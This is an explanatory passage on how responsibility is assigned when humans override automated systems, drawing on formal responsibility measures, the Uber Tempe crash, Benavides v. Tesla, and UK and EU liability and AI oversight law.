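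Randomising only after a doctor asks to override is much more efficient. If complications fall from 16% to 12% when the override takes effect, about 1,200 requests in each group are enough to detect the difference. But this means sometimes carrying out advice that a doctor has just rejected, which is acceptable only when both treatments are reasonable.

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which offers a substitute when neither experiment is possible. Judges who override often then see the same mix of cases as judges who seldom do. *Man and machine* cites work by Angelova and colleagues that uses random assignment to study overrides. Comparing the two groups can still mislead if the judges who override more also differ in skill.

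An analyst can also report a range instead of guessing the missing outcomes. In the Dane County cases where judges saw the score, they gave 17.1% of people a signature bond against its recommendation, and those people's behaviour shows who was right. In another 7.4%, they imposed bail on people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody can see how those people would have behaved on one. The judges may have been right about all of them or none, so these cases alone make the difference between the judges' error rate and the score's uncertain by 7.4 percentage points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived the tightest limits the trial allowed, which were narrow enough to show that the score alone did worse on two of the three outcomes.

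## Assigning responsibility when the combined system fails

Comparing outcomes over thousands of cases can show whether overrides help. After an accident, though, an investigator has to explain a single case, and can start from the written contract if there is one.

### Four ways a contract can fail

Suppose the car with the verified emergency brake hits an obstacle. There are four possible explanations, and each points to a different party.

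| What went wrong | Example | Who has to answer for it first |
|---|---|---|
| The component broke its guarantee | Nobody touched the pedals, but the brake started late | The manufacturer |
| The person broke the assumption | A driver who knew the limit on overrides held the accelerator down to beat a traffic light | The driver |
| People could not meet the assumption | The proof allowed overrides of a fifth of a second, and a startled driver needs longer than that to lift a foot | Whoever chose the assumption or sold the car relying on it |
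| The specification was wrong | The brake did everything the engineers had proved, but the proof covered only obstacles in the car's own lane | Whoever wrote or approved the specification |

Several of these can be true of the same accident. A brake may start late during an override that was also too long.

Once the operator has broken the assumption, the contract requires nothing of the component, so the manufacturer can truthfully say that its product met the contract. This does not establish who was at fault. An engineer wrote the assumption to make a theorem true, and the operator may never have heard of it. To blame the operator, an investigator also has to show that the operator knew or should have known what was expected, was able to do it, and had no good reason to do something else. For example, a pilot who disregards a collision advisory because of a stall warning breaks the assumption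 in the ACAS X proof but is flying correctly. The investigator must also show that keeping to the assumption would have prevented the harm.

The second and third explanations are the hardest to tell apart. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, popularised a substitution test for this purpose, in which investigators consider whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that position. If most would have, replacing the operator will not prevent the next accident. The European radar data suggest that trained pilots follow only about 55% of advisories, and it makes little sense to explain the rest as hundreds of separate personal failings. The test is more useful for deciding what to fix than for judging guilt. It doesn't settle guilt, since most drivers sometimes speed and are still at fault when they do.

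### A number for responsibility

The contract identifies the parties but not how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on what would have happened otherwise. An act is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the fewest other changes needed before that party's act becomes decisive. If no other changes would make it decisive, the degree is zero.

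In their voting example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result by switching their vote, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has responsibility 1/6.

Now suppose a dose of 80 units reaches a patient only if a pharmacist and a nurse both approve it, and both do. Either could have stopped it by refusing, so k is 0 and responsibility is 1 for each of them. Adding a third approver who also signs leaves all three at 1, so the extra signature doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

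The answer is different when either of two errors would be enough to cause the failure. Suppose a car's software fails to recognise an obstacle, and a mechanic has left the brakes disconnected. Correcting only one error would not have prevented the crash. Each error becomes decisive only after one change, the correction of the other, so k is 1 and each party has responsibility 1/2. This result is less satisfying, since the mechanic's score is lower only because the programmer was careless too.

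The two approvers' scores add up to 2, so the measure does not divide responsibility into shares. A court that has to split damages needs another method.

The measure also leaves out what each party knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility a party could expect to bear given its beliefs before acting. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates the difference with ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who it is. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

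In a hospital, the same definition can assign more blame to the manager than to the nurse. Suppose one order in 500 is dangerous and the nurse approves everything. The nurse's blame for any single order is 1/500. A manager who knows that nurses approve everything and that 1,000 orders pass through each week should expect two dangerous ones a week. The chance of at least one is about 86%, so if a better procedure would have caught them all, the manager's blame for a week with a harmful order is 0.86. This calculation uses only what people actually believed, while a court would also consider what they should have known.

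### Limits of the measure

Counting only the smallest set of changes needed to make a party's action decisive can hide large differences between parties. Suppose an emergency stop works only if a supervisor turns a key while either of two operators presses a button, and nobody does anything. All three people get 1/2, although the stop cannot work without the supervisor. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism and suggests using the Shapley value instead. The parties join a group one at a time, and each party's value is the share of all possible orders in which its joining makes the difference. The supervisor then gets 2/3 and each operator 1/6, which add up to 1.

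*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses how people's judgements of cause also depend on what they regard as normal, and reviews a refined definition of causation that takes this into account. This matters for operators because "normal" can mean what the manual prescribes or what operators typically do. A pilot who responds after nine seconds departs from the manual but may be typical of pilots. An investigator who takes the manual as the norm will tend to find that the pilot caused the accident, while one who takes typical behaviour as the norm will look at the design.

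Most failures of shared control involve a sequence of decisions in which each party reacts to what the other has just done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou and Singla, 2022) extends the analysis to such sequences. In its model, several agents act in turn or together, each seeing only part of the situation. To test whether an action mattered, the analyst changes it, keeps the chance events the same, and works out how the agents would have responded from then on.

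They argue that a good measure should count how many of the actual causes an agent takes part in and consider whether the agent can manipulate its own score. The simple formula can be manipulated if it treats each act separately. A machine that makes one error sufficient for the harm has responsibility 1. If it makes a second such error, neither error is decisive any longer and each scores 1/2, so the second error makes the machine appear less responsible.

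Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation. Two parties with five possible actions at each of ten steps can produce about 95 trillion joint sequences of actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences and concentrates on the promising ones instead of trying them all.

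Even with a faster search, the main difficulty is modeling how the person would have reacted. An analyst can't tell from the log of a single crash whether the driver would have looked up if the car had sounded an alarm three seconds earlier, and two experts with different models of the driver will assign different scores. The measure is still useful for checking the structure of an argument, for instance whether an alleged cause would have made any difference.

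### The dispute over human oversight

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over the system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

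*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and, when something goes wrong, as the person responsible. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

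Approval rates for coding agents support the first part of his argument, at least for frequent and repetitive requests. The Dane County trial, in which judges did better than the risk score alone, is evidence against it. Oversight can therefore work, but a policy that only requires a person to be present does not ensure that it does.

Some reasons for keeping a person in charge also don't depend on accuracy. Somebody denied bail can ask a judge for reasons and appeal, and a judge can refuse an instruction that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person may be a designer rather than the operator. A reviewer who may have to answer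 for a decision also has a reason to resist an employer who wants every case approved.

This argument supports holding reviewers accountable only when they were really able to refuse. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case, or whose manager questions every rejection, cannot really refuse. Elish's and Green's objections apply fully in these cases, but much less to a judge who has time, evidence and independence.

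### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

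The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then pause for one second to avoid braking for false alarms. If the hardest braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, leaving any further action to the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

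Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second operator in its cars. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

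Uber had no formal proof, but its safety argument was structured like a contract in which the car would be safe if the operator watched the road and intervened. Vasquez was not watching the road. Relying on her to do so was already doubtful, because it required a lone operator to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. The specification also left out pedestrians like Herzberg. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would the Volvo's automatic braking. Vasquez and Uber therefore each have a degree of responsibility close to 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

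In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash is often cited as a moral crumple zone, and its outcome fits that description better than the facts of the crash do. Vasquez had working controls, a clear job and several seconds in which an attentive driver could have braked, so she had more control than the crew of flight 447 did. But it is hard to defend that she was the only party to face a criminal penalty, when she had no say over the disabled automatic braking, the one-second pause or the number of operators in the car.

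### Benavides v. Tesla

The verdict over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, divided the fault. The facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what could go to trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph, which overrode the speed control but left the steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon,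 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

McGee's override made the crash much harder to avoid. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes recovered data showing that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 55 m to stop from 62 mph but only 29 m from 45 mph. Even immediate braking from 62 mph might only have slowed the car to about 15 mph before impact.

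McGee accepted that driving safely was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. Tesla argued that he was therefore the sole cause of the crash. According to its manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, and neither condition held.

In contract terms, Tesla was arguing that the assumption had failed and so it owed nothing. Under Florida product law, however, a product must be safe enough in any reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. Tesla could foresee McGee's misuse because its data had already recorded it. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which temporarily locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often got round a lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla neither retrained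 him nor significantly restricted his use. It also let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads for which, according to the manual, the system was not intended.

Judge Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes and that a jury could find Tesla's design to be one of them. The plaintiffs' experts argued that the design led drivers to rely on Autopilot too much. But one expert conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and the other never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated.

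An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first such case with a third-party victim. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judgment requires Tesla to pay its share of the compensation, more than $42 million, and $200 million in punitive damages.

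Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that its automatic braking was designed only for objects in the car's own lane and path, and that holding manufacturers liable when a reckless driver overrides a safety feature would discourage them from offering such features. If Tesla is right about the braking, the component met its specification, and the dispute is over whether the specification was good enough. The argument about incentives has some force, but a rule under which any override clears the manufacturer would give it little reason to act on evidence like the 23 strikeouts.

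Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups told the court that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot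 crash verdict*. If the court bases that cap on Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla proposes, punitive damages would fall to about $127 million.

### Who answers under British and European law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility according to who was in control. A person sitting in the driving position while an authorised self-driving feature drives the car is a "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's driving.

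The immunity can end with a handoff. If the car asks the user to take over, it must keep driving for a set period, after which the user is responsible whether or not they have taken the controls. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, much as the United Nations rules require. The user's liability and a proof about the handoff therefore both depend on the assumption that the period is long enough for a person to take over. If the period is too short, the Act could create the moral crumple zone it was meant to prevent. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

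Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Companies and agencies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

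These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the human oversight duties for the Annex III uses have not changed.

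Article 14 partly answers Green's criticism, because it places the first duty on the designer and explicitly mentions over-reliance. But it does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. A provider could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning about over-reliance without knowing whether the overseer notices one dangerous output in ten or nine in ten.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive will govern compensation for harm caused by products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. As in Florida, courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective.

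Under the directive, unlike Florida law, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the third party. On the Florida jury's figures, a European court that found the car defective would make the manufacturer pay the full compensation of roughly $130 million instead of its 33% share. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, so a driver hurt by his own override may recover less than a bystander. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability, which could include a company that edits and resells verified software.

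### The records an investigator needs

To find out whether the component broke its guarantee, an investigator needs the software version, the sensor readings, every command the machine issued and the command that actually took effect. During an override, the machine should keep recording what it would have done. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the override caused the crash or the machine would have crashed anyway.

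An investigator can tell whether the person broke the proof's assumption only if the log shows the person's inputs, who had control at each moment, and when each warning began and what form it took. The times must come from one clock, or from clocks that the investigator can align. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and a log that placed it a second earlier would have made it look as if the operator had ignored it.

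Neither kind of record can show that the assumption was unrealistic. Showing that requires data from many other users, such as how often drivers exceed the permitted override or how many planted errors reviewers catch, and evidence of what the company knew. McGee's 23 strikeouts were records of this kind. To show that the specification was wrong, an investigator needs the specification itself, the list of assumptions, the hazards the designers considered and rejected, and the names of those who approved each version.

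The first two kinds of record are in the machine, and most of the rest are in the company's files. An investigator who has only the machine's log can show that the component failed or that the person broke the assumption, but not that the assumption or the specification was bad. If the component worked as designed, the operator is then the only party left to blame, so a moral crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it.

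The company under investigation may also hold the only usable copy of the log. In the Florida case, the car uploaded a snapshot of the collision to Tesla's servers within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla said for years that it did not have the data, until a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the car's copy in 2024. Tesla then found that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce it, but ordered the company to pay the cost of the recovery. At trial both sides relied on the snapshot, Tesla to show that McGee had time to react and the plaintiffs to show that the car had detected the danger and given no warning.
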